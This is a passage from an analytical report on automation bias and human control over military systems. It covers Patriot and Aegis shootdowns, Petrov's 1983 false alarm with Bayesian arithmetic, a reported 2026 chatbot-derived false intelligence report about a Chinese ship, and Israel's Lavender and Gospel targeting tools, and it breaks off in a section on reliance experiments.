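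Hawley recommends that crews build trust from experience, one situation at a time, by practising on difficult cases they have not seen before. After 2003, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to the firing process and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training much, and it still moved people on before they became expert. Similar mistakes kept occurring in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. These test results are stronger evidence than the two shootdowns because they come from repeated trials held after the Army knew what to look for.

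### Army and Navy practice compared

If the trouble lay in how the Army used Patriot, another service with similar technology might have done better. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can automate much of an engagement, but the services differ in doctrine, crew training and certification, and system settings. CSET concludes that choices in these areas can make an organisation prone to automation bias, and that efforts to reduce it can succeed, though mishaps remain possible.

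The comparison shows that the technology leaves militaries a choice in how they use it. Patriot's own history supports this, since the Army discouraged the automatic mode in 1984 and relied on it in 2003. But the comparison cannot show how many lives the Navy's approach saves. The two systems do different jobs, and a cruiser at sea does not face the same conditions as a battery with 41,000 friendly flights overhead. Mistaken shootdowns are also so rare that one more or one fewer would change the comparison, and a service may have a clean record because its crews are good or because they seldom faced a confusing case. Testing both services' crews on the same simulated attacks, with some friendly aircraft mislabelled, and counting both wrong shots and missed missiles would help separate these causes.

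The Navy is also an awkward model because the worst mistake in this section happened on an Aegis ship, where the problem was hardly too much faith in the computer. Training crews to be suspicious of automation would have done little for the officer who never looked at his readout. Fogarty made a more relevant proposal, that missile exercises include drones flying like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated attackers. *Vincennes* had left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two of the usual preparatory exercises for the region, though Fogarty still rated its training adequate.

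The month after CSET published its comparison, another Aegis cruiser made a mistake that looks more like Patriot's. On 22 December 2024 USS *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* over the Red Sea. US Central Command announced that both crew members had ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, published a year later, found that the ship had mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, and it faulted the captain's decision to fire. The shootdown counts against the idea that the Navy had solved a problem that the Army had not, because *Gettysburg* fired on an aircraft from its own carrier group, whose flights it should have been better placed to recognise than almost anyone. A single shootdown does not refute CSET's comparison, however, because CSET had allowed for mishaps.

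## Two false alarms stopped by people: the Soviet missile warning of 1983 and the Chinese ship report of 2026

The air-defence crews learned too late what they had fired at, but in two other cases people caught the mistake in time. In September 1983, a Soviet officer told his superiors that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. In the spring of 2026, according to CNN, US officials called off the boarding of a Chinese ship after finding that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. The Soviet officer knew that his warning came from a computer and had reasons to doubt it, whereas the Americans had what looked like an ordinary intelligence report.

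### Five missiles on a Soviet screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded at Serpukhov-15, a bunker about 100 kilometres south of Moscow that monitored satellites watching for American missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command that night, had just come on duty. The system showed one missile on its way, then another, and eventually five, as Sweeney recounts in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022).

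Petrov's job was to watch the equipment and report attack warnings to his superiors. He had no authority to launch anything, and he could not hold back the alarm. Once the computer had classified a signal as a launch, it automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, especially if it had counted more than one missile. Petrov could only add his own assessment, and he reported that the alarm was false. If he had done nothing, his superiors would have had only the computer's assessment, although DePastino, in an account for an American veterans' group, writes that he may have saved the world "through his inaction".

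He had several reasons to doubt the warning. In training he had learned that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, but the screen showed five. Neither telescopes nor ground radar had confirmed a launch. The satellite system, Oko (Russian for "eye"), was also new.

Some of these reasons were better than others. The first depended on an assumption about American plans, and would have misled him if the United States had opened with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. The missing radar confirmation meant little in the first minutes, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. The newness of the system justified discounting any alarm, true or false. Together, the reasons still made a respectable case, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* somewhat undersells by attributing his decision to a "gut feeling".

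The usual explanation for the 1983 alarm is that sunlight reflected off high clouds and the satellite's sensor registered it as a rocket's flame. If so, a single error produced all five missile reports, and an officer who counted each new report as further confirmation would have become more certain without any new evidence.

### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Few people seriously doubt that the 1983 alarm happened or that Petrov called it false. They disagree about what the Soviet leadership would have done if he had confirmed it. In the popular version, Petrov stopped a nuclear war. The PIR Center, a Russian research institute, asks in *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) whether the feat was fact or fiction, and dates the story's popularity in Western media to 1993.

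Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, thought that leaders told of an attack, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated. The timing also made a mistake more dangerous, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, twenty-five days before the false alarm.

The argument against the popular version rests on Soviet plans for nuclear war. The Soviet Union built its nuclear forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s it was working towards an option to launch while an attack was under way, but even under that option it meant to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory. A satellite alarm could at most have led the General Staff, with the political leadership, to issue a preliminary command, which would have made the forces ready to retaliate without firing anything. Before that decision, the alarm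 would have passed from Petrov's post through the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, where someone would probably have recognised it as false.

This second argument is stronger because it rests on how the Soviet forces worked, while Blair was predicting how leaders would behave when frightened. But some danger remained. The command centres above Petrov would have seen an alarm from the same satellites, so they were a safeguard only if one of them had other evidence. A preliminary command would also have made Soviet forces readier to fire when Washington and Moscow already expected the worst of each other. Petrov probably did not save the world single-handed, but he made a dangerous chain of events less likely. He could not have known how the night would end, and it took courage to contradict the computers, whose role in judging attacks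 was a point of pride for the system's designers.

The Soviet plan also left time for doubt, because a country that could still retaliate after an attack could wait a few minutes to find out whether an alarm was real. A country that intends to fire before the enemy's missiles land has much less time to check, even if its duty officers have good judgement.

### What a second alarm adds

A calculation with invented numbers makes Petrov's caution easier to assess. Suppose the chance that an attack begins in a given hour is 1 in 10 million, or about one attack in 1,100 years. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks. In an hour without one, it raises a false alarm 1 time in 10,000, which works out at about one every 14 months. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance of an attack after a single alarm:

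$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 10^{-7}}{0.99 \times 10^{-7} + 10^{-4} \times (1 - 10^{-7})} \approx 0.001$$

Even with a system that catches nearly every attack, the chance that an alarm is real is about 1 in 1,000. Over 10 million hours there would be about one real alarm and 1,000 false ones, and the officer on duty cannot tell whether a given alarm is real.

A radar with the same error rates, and with errors independent of the satellite's, would raise a false alarm in the same hour as only one in 10,000 of the satellite's false alarms. The expected number of false alarms would therefore fall from 1,000 to 0.1, while a real attack would still set off both systems about 98 per cent of the time. If both systems raised an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 0.98 in 1.08, or roughly 90 per cent.

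The result changes completely if the second alarm tends to repeat the first one's mistakes:

| Evidence in the invented example | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm | about 1 in 1,000 |
| One alarm from a system with a tenth as many false alarms | about 1 in 100 |
| Two alarms, where the second repeats 90 per cent of the first's mistakes | about 1 in 900 |
| Two alarms with unrelated mistakes | about 9 in 10 |

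Independent confirmation matters more here than a high confidence score, because the computer will give a high score to sunlight that looks exactly like a rocket flame, and will do so again a minute later. For one alarm to make an attack 90 per cent likely, the system could raise a false alarm only about once in 100 million hours, or 11,000 years, and nobody could test a sensor for long enough to establish that. Alarms from two ordinary sensors would be as convincing if the sensors' errors were unrelated, which is hard to arrange if they share software or a power supply.

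The starting probability matters as well. An officer who thought an attack a hundred times more likely, perhaps because of the airliner, would put the chance after one alarm at about 9 per cent. That is a serious risk, but a false alarm would still be ten times as likely as a real one. A second sensor can also lower the estimate by detecting nothing. In this example, if a radar should have seen the missiles by now and has not, the chance of an attack would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

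### A cargo manifest and a chatbot

CNN published the story of the Chinese ship on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, the events took place that spring, during the US war with Iran. They began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.

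A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about this material. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases, and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The report circulated widely in the military. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials treated it as regular intelligence.

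Armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The operation to intercept the ship did not go ahead.

This account rests entirely on unnamed sources, and some parts have more support than others. The technology site Slashdot reproduces much of the original wording in *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Four sources described the plan to intercept. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

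CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* suggests the difference may be small, quoting a former senior official who described the government's own tools as mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions. A defence official later told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). The official neither confirmed nor denied the episode.

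Outlets in several countries soon repeated the story, which makes it look better supported than it is. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and the Indian and Israeli versions are all based on CNN's reporting, so they count as one report. Repetition also introduced small errors. The Indian Express attributes the two memorable quotations to different sources, which makes one person's opinion look like agreement between two people.

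US senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, all senior Democrats on committees that oversee intelligence or defence, have asked for an investigation. They want inspectors general to have unrestricted access to information on the ship case and on the reported use of outdated data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. Their letter relies on public reports and adds no new evidence, as Gulf News notes in *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. An inspector general could examine the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, which would settle most of the open questions.

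### How the standard format hid the chatbot

Military decision-makers are used to treating standard intelligence reports as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, one of the fullest retellings of the incident. This habit is sensible because, until recently, a trained person had to spend hours reading the material, choosing the wording and deciding how sure to sound. The finished format was therefore decent evidence that somebody had done the work. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds from a wrong answer, so the format is now almost no evidence that anyone has checked the contents.

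The format also hid the claim's source, which officials needed to know in order to doubt it. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, readers would have seen where it came from and might have asked to see the manifest. The report presented the answer as an analyst's finding, so officials acted on a machine's output without knowing it, which is an unusual form of algorithmic authority. Petrov could discount Oko because he knew it was new, but these officials could not judge how far to trust a chatbot when they did not know one had been used.

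For the same reason, automation bias does not describe the officials well. As far as they knew, they were relying on a colleague. It may describe the analyst better, but that depends on whether a careful reader could have seen from the manifest and the intercepts that the answer was wrong. No public account settles this. The analyst may have missed the error while checking, or may not have checked at all.

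The evidence probably also looked broader than it was. The chatbot had drawn on both public information and signals intelligence, so a reader could reasonably have thought that two different kinds of source corroborated the claim. But if neither source identified the cargo as nuclear components until the chatbot combined them, that identification rested on the chatbot alone and counts as one alarm in the terms of the invented example.

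Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. Feng (2026) quotes him in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story. His advice is generally good, but the false report might have passed that check because its claim already drew on more than one source. It would be better to have a second person read the manifest and identify the cargo without seeing the chatbot's answer. Analysts could also attach the original passage to each important claim, so that anyone about to act on the claim can read it.

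A label stating that AI had helped to write the report would have been useful, though perhaps not for long, because readers will stop noticing such labels if most reports carry them. The same label would also apply to an analyst who used a chatbot to correct grammar and to one who used it to identify nuclear components, which is much riskier. To distinguish between them, the label would have to show which claims came from AI.

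Time should have been less of a problem here than in 1983, because a ballistic missile from America reaches Russia in about half an hour, while a cargo ship's voyage takes days or weeks. The officials seem to have met all three tests of control, with enough time, access to independent information (the original intelligence) and the power to refuse, which they used, but they had no reason to check that intelligence until the last moment.

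Nobody has publicly explained that reason. If every boarding requires a review of the underlying intelligence, the safeguard worked, though uncomfortably late. But if the false report was caught only because one official happened to be suspicious, the next one could get through.

### The same mistake without a chatbot

American intelligence made mistakes of this kind long before chatbots. In 1993 US officials wrongly believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Officials had checked the target against several databases, but none had the embassy's new address.

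These cases make it hard to blame the 2026 error on AI alone. People misread cargo and trusted outdated records on their own, and the Belgrade databases shared the same error. The *Yinhe* case also suggests that intercepting a Chinese ship does not have to lead to war, although an armed boarding during a war with Iran would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port.

The best answer to this objection is that a faster tool can do harm even if its reports are no worse than a person's. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to write and distribute reports quickly, and that younger analysts are more inclined to trust the tools. One source said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." If one report in a hundred contains a serious mistake, an office that writes five times as many reports will send out five times as many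 serious mistakes, probably with the same number of reviewers to catch them.

Officials also told CNN that the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different instructions, with no single standard for checking AI-generated information before anyone acts on it. One source said that this chatbot's "hallucination" (plausible but false output) was not an isolated case. That claim is worth taking seriously, but the source did not say how often such errors occur. Nobody has published a comparison of error rates in machine-written and human-written intelligence reports, so we can't conclude from the ship case that machine-written reports are worse.

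The agencies had reasons to adopt these tools. Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press report that a Silicon Valley company had used AI to analyse unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking, and that the results far exceeded those of human analysts working alone. A search that turns up more suspects is valuable when investigators will check each one before acting, but its false positives matter much more if the results go straight into a finished report. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy would give AI tools to some three million personnel, which makes it more urgent to decide which uses need that check.

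### Commitments on nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises about human control of AI concern nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use them. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees this as a sign of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch.

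The following month, Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence act for fiscal 2025. The act made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This statement of policy does not specify what the people taking those actions must know or how they should check it.

Newer American policy is broader. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, replaced the Biden administration's main directive on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it calls for controllable systems and clear accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers the memorandum and an executive order from the same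 week more cautious than the administration's earlier policy. Both readings have some basis, since the memorandum calls for faster adoption as well as control over the systems adopted.

The nuclear commitments only partly address the 1983 failure. They would rule out a system that launched missiles on the strength of a satellite alarm, but Petrov's bunker had no such system. People already held the power to decide, and the fault was in the information on its way to them. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review (2022) came closer to the problem because it committed the United States to keeping a person in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as carrying it out. That wording would protect a post like Petrov's but would not guarantee the person in it a second, independent sensor.

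None of these nuclear commitments covers the Chinese ship. Boarding a cargo vessel is a conventional operation, even when the vessel belongs to a nuclear power and the fighting that follows might become nuclear. Extending the same rule to boardings would not have helped much, because people sent out the report, planned the interception and prepared to carry it out.

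## Israel's target recommendation systems in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers who used a program called Lavender in the autumn of 2023 knew that it had produced their targets, unlike the officials who nearly had a Chinese ship boarded without knowing that the claim came from a chatbot. Several of the officers said that they also knew roughly one target in ten was wrong, and that the army had authorised them to act on the program's lists with almost no checking. The army denies this.

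The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel responded by bombing Gaza, where some 2.3 million people lived. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. That is an average of more than 300 a day.

### Buildings and people

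The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. According to the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), the program combines data from many separate datasets and suggests objects that may be linked to an armed group, and an analyst then investigates them. Little else is public about how it works. Human Rights Watch (2024), a campaigning organisation, notes in its analysis of four of the army's digital tools that Israeli officers have openly said such tools let them produce in days as many targets as once took a year.

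Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the investigation that revealed its existence. The program learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and looks for those characteristics in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine" and gives examples of such characteristics, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People who have fled a bombardment may well change phones and move often too.

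Human Rights Watch thinks that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, a technique that one of the unit's officers described in a presentation in February 2023. The program learns from a group of people the army already suspects and a far larger group whose status it has not confirmed, so it has no confirmed civilians to learn from. When someone in the second group scores highly, the army cannot tell from the score whether he is an undiscovered militant or a civilian with similar contacts and habits.

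A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when they enter a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works.

### The cut-off

Someone has to choose the rating at which a person is added to the list of targets. The same Unit 8200 officer mentioned this step in his 2023 lecture: "We rank the results and determine the threshold".

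Commanders should choose the threshold, even though it looks like a technical setting, because the choice depends on the aims and limits of the war. Lowering the threshold identifies more militants but also wrongly marks more civilians. Engineers can estimate both effects, but they have no special knowledge of how many wrongly marked civilians an army should accept to find one more militant.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a strict threshold yields 20,000 names, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and a lower one yields 37,000, of which 10 per cent are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises the number of errors from 1,000 to 3,700. Of the 17,000 added names, 2,700 are wrong, or about 16 per cent. A commander who hears only the average for the whole list will underestimate the risk that a person added by the lower threshold was listed wrongly.

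In practice, the army seems to have adjusted the threshold to the demand for targets. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that on days without enough highly rated targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his team to bring more. A man could then become a target even if the army had learned nothing new about him.

The definition of a militant mattered as much. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A program that learns from those workers' phone records will tend to find more people like them. B. recalled periods when the army used a broader definition and the system "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". The software was applying the definition it had, so better engineering would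 not have prevented this.

### A sample of several hundred

+972, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, carried out the investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to find targets. He shared their testimony with The Guardian before publication, so the newspaper's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) mostly repeats the same evidence, though its reporters also interviewed people about earlier wars.

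According to the officers, senior commanders were the only people Israel targeted for bombing in their homes during those wars. Analysts had to establish each man's rank, address and whereabouts from several pieces of evidence, a process they called incrimination. This was manageable for a few dozen people. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, but it had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

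Lavender had until then been an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved it for general use. From then on, the officers said, they had to treat its output more or less as an order and did not have to examine the intelligence behind a name. Four of the six said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people at its peak.

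For junior suspects, the only remaining check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he did this by listening to a voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Checking for a male voice caught the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. The score based on the phone's history would then apply to the brother, the tracking program would report when he got home, and the voice would be male. B. said that phones passed on to sons, brothers or other men accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. Every stage relied on the same link between a phone and a name, so an error in that link affected all of them.

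By the three tests in the first section, this approval was hardly a judgement. The officer had 20 seconds, and his only independent information was the sound of a voice, which gave him a reason to refuse only if the voice was female. The officers understood how reliable the system was, so "automation bias" is a poor name for the problem. Algorithmic authority usually grows out of habit, but if their account is right, the army granted it here as a matter of policy.

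### Errors and hours

Two simple calculations show the scale of what the officers describe. (Both are arithmetic from the reported figures, and neither total comes from the officers or the army.)

$$37{,}000 \times 0.10 = 3{,}700 \text{ people wrongly marked}$$

$$37{,}000 \times 20 \text{ seconds} = 740{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 206 \text{ hours}$$

One person working eight hours a day could therefore have approved the entire list in 26 days. The first total is an expected number of mistaken entries, not deaths, because the check for a male voice would have removed some of those entries and nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked. The second total depends on the habits of one officer.

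Another officer defended the short check by saying that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". Whether he was right depends on how thorough a check he meant. The table is based on a hypothetical team of 50 reviewers, each working eight hours a day.

| Time spent on each name | Total for 37,000 names | Time needed by 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | half a day |
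| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 15 days |
| 8 hours | 296,000 hours | 740 days |

His case against the old process is good if it took anything like a day per person, but much weaker against a ten-minute check, which might be enough to find out whether a phone had recently changed hands. Reviewers also seem to have had some time to spare, since by B.'s own figures they spent 20 seconds on each of 60 names, or 20 minutes of a working day. And the army had created most of the workload by adding every junior member to the list of targets.

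The 10 per cent error rate may also be too low. It implies that 33,300 of the 37,000 names were correct, but according to the Guardian, American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. Even if it had 30,000 members and Lavender found them all, 7,000 of the names, or 19 per cent, belonged to other people. Islamic Jihad's fighters would account for some of these, and the estimates may have been too low. But anyone with a link to Hamas may also have been counted as a correct result in the sample, or accuracy may have fallen when the army lowered the threshold.

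### How the test replaced the checks

According to the officers, the army misinterpreted the result. The sample was probably large enough, since a result of 90 per cent from 300 people has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, which is good enough for most purposes.

A sample like this estimates how many names on a list are wrong but doesn't identify which ones. According to one officer, the reasoning that followed was that nobody had to be certain about a particular name, because "statistically it's fine". A factory might accept a batch of light bulbs on this basis, since a customer can return a faulty one. But when the decision is whether to kill a particular man, an error rate of one in ten is a strong reason to keep checking.

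The result also applied only to the list as it stood when the staff drew the sample. B. said the threshold and the definition of a militant kept changing, and another officer said Palestinians changed phones all the time during the war. Any such change after the sample could have altered the error rate. The officers do not mention a second sample, and B. said the system "has proven itself".

Checking who had died in the strikes might have exposed the change. In earlier wars, after attacking a person, the army found out whether he was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. According to +972 Magazine, it stopped doing this for junior targets to save time. Officers learned from the air force only whether the building had blown up, so the assessment step of the kill chain described in the first section counted a destroyed building as a success,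 whoever had been inside. The army therefore had no routine way to discover that the 90 per cent figure was out of date.

B. offered a more serious defence of Lavender. He trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and admitted that he had lost people himself. Grieving analysts under pressure might well have drawn up a worse list, and nobody has published an error rate for human analysts in this war. His argument supports using the software to draw up the list, but it is also consistent with having a second person, or even a second program using different data, check the list for mistakes.

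### The army's account

The IDF rejects most of this. It published its fullest reply in June 2024, and in the version updated in October 2026 it still calls the media's central claims "completely false". It has made similar points to journalists.

| Subject | The officers' account | The IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Rates people by how likely they are to be militants | Organises and cross-references existing intelligence |
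| What it produces | Up to 37,000 people marked for possible strikes | No list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Human review of junior suspects | A check that the target is male | Independent examination by an analyst, then approval by an authorised intelligence officer |
| Civilian deaths | A fixed allowance for each junior suspect | A separate assessment for each strike |

Both sides agree that the two programs exist, that the army uses them in identifying targets and that a person formally approves each strike. They also agree that a member of Hamas's military wing is a lawful target whatever his rank. All six officers accepted, to some degree, the army's complaint that Hamas operates among civilians and under civilian buildings.

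The IDF's denial is weakest on the first row. The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in his 2023 presentation, its own officer had described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes to be Lavender or something built on the same technology. Even if he was describing a different program, a program that makes such predictions would still exist.

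The evidence on human review is harder to weigh. The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be partly true, since staff can ignore a strict rule, but they cannot both be entirely true, because the officers say that the army itself authorised the shortcut. The officers' account is more credible because some of the most damaging details come from people who defended the system, but their disagreement about timing weakens it. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, which is about when the others say that approval for general use arrived. Another said that the tracking programs took in everyone on Lavender's list a few weeks later.

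The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research body, concluded that the army's use of AI had been more about speed than accuracy. But RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems. If the army kept records of how long each name stayed on a reviewer's screen before approval, they would settle the argument about the 20 seconds.

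### Three causes of harm

Public debate about Lavender tends to conflate three problems: the program's mistakes, the lack of review, and the number of civilians commanders allowed their forces to kill. Each has a different remedy, and the number of civilian deaths allowed probably matters most.

An officer called A. gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and Lavender was wrong about ten of the men, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. Taking the ten mistaken names off the list would save 110 civilians. The other 900 would still die, in strikes on men whom the software had identified correctly and whom a careful reviewer would have approved. If the army replaced the ten names with real militants from further down the list, the correction would reduce civilian deaths by ten instead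 of 110.

Better review would have prevented some deaths that had nothing to do with Lavender's ratings. One officer recalled that his team located a target at home at eight in the evening and the air force bombed the house at three in the morning. The man had left by then, and two other families with children were in the building. Lavender may have rated him correctly, but nobody checked that he was still there before the strike.

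Commanders set the allowance for civilian deaths. One of the six officers put it at up to 20 civilians for each junior militant early in the war, and another at up to 15. B. said it was 15 in the first week, dropped to five and then rose again. When the target was a senior commander, it sometimes exceeded 100. These figures have wider support than the 20-second figure. The NZ Herald cites Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that gathers soldiers' testimony, for a ratio of about 15 civilians to one low-level member. It also cites a former IDF legal adviser who said the acceptable number in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. An American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State said his forces typically allowed no civilian deaths for a low-level commander.

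A limit also depends on somebody counting the people in the house. According to the officers, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had apparently left:

$$\text{estimated occupants} = \text{pre-war residents} \times (1 - \text{share evacuated})$$

Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes the same method and adds that the army would not typically watch the house to see who was in it. The formula can estimate a neighbourhood's population correctly and still be wrong about every house. For example, if half the people have left a district where ten houses had ten residents each, the software counts five people in every house. If five families have gone and five have stayed, five houses are empty and five contain ten people, but the software's count puts all ten within a limit of five. The error is worse where relatives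 have moved in together, and one officer said that his team bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

The evacuation figures came largely from mobile phones. Israel had cut Gaza's electricity, so a family whose phones had died could appear to have left. Human Rights Watch also found data that the army had apparently posted online by accident, whose population figures matched a census from about ten years earlier.

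The army's choice of targets can matter more than the accuracy of the Gospel software. Israeli officers use the term "power targets" for high-rises and public buildings, and several of them said that destroying these is meant to put pressure on Hamas through the civilian population. The IDF's spokesperson said that power targets made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days. One of the seven current and former intelligence personnel who spoke for +972 Magazine's earlier investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, said that there would "always be a floor in the high-rise" with some link to Hamas. A program could find that link correctly every time, but whether one office justifies bringing down the tower is a separate decision that does not depend on the software's accuracy.

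### What the law requires of the check

Human Rights Watch does not regard these tools as autonomous weapons, since a person decides on each attack. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, to presume in cases of doubt that someone is a civilian, and to take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch concludes that forces break these laws if they act on a program's output without enough scrutiny and civilians suffer as a result, and that such attacks could be war crimes. This finding is conditional because the organisation could not document when the army had used each tool or what other intelligence the army had combined with the output.

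The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned more generally that people under pressure tend to rely too heavily on systems like these, and that a faster tempo can leave too little time to examine the sources. Human Rights Watch cites both warnings, which closely match the officers' account.

The fixed allowance raises a different legal problem, because an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and both vary from strike to strike. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions, but that an army "can't just set a tolerable number for a category of targets". The IDF accepts the rule and says that it assesses every strike individually. It adds, correctly, that a commander's decision is judged only on what the commander knew beforehand.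 But that makes the duty to take feasible precautions more important, because a commander who does not have the house checked will know very little about the likely harm to civilians.

The IDF and its critics describe the limits on machine recommendations in nearly the same words. The IDF says that an entry in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for treating someone as a target, and Human Rights Watch, in the press release *Gaza*, called for no targeting decision to rest *solely* on a machine-learning tool. A reviewer who listens to a voice for 20 seconds has arguably met that standard, because the approval then rests on both the program and the voice. The rule would protect more people if it listed the mistakes a reviewer must be able to catch. Missing that a phone has a new user should be near the top.

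## Experiments on whether soldiers follow a machine's advice

The officers who described Lavender knew how long they had looked at each name, but not how many mistakes they had missed. An experiment can measure missed mistakes because the researcher decides in advance which advice will be wrong and counts the people who follow it. Results so far are mixed. American cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians of the same age, and Israeli military personnel were wary of targets recommended by a machine, especially when many civilians might die. However, ordinary users of an AI assistant reportedly accepted wrong answers about three-quarters of the time.

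### Counting two kinds of error

In the usual design, a person first judges something alone, such as whether an aircraft is friendly, then receives advice from a machine or a human analyst and may change the answer. The first answer shows what the person would have decided without help. If the advice agrees with that answer, researchers cannot tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the advice.

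Two rates then describe the mistakes:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice followed}}{\text{wrong advice received}} \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{right advice received}}$$

Over-reliance in this sense covers only half of automation bias, because it leaves out cases where a person misses a problem that the machine failed to flag. Under-reliance is broader than algorithm aversion, because a stubborn person may reject correct advice from people as well as machines.

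The table gives an invented example of 100 rounds in which the advice always contradicts the first answer. The machine is right in 80 of them. In a questionnaire, both teams rate their trust in the machine at 6 out of 10.

| | Team A | Team B |
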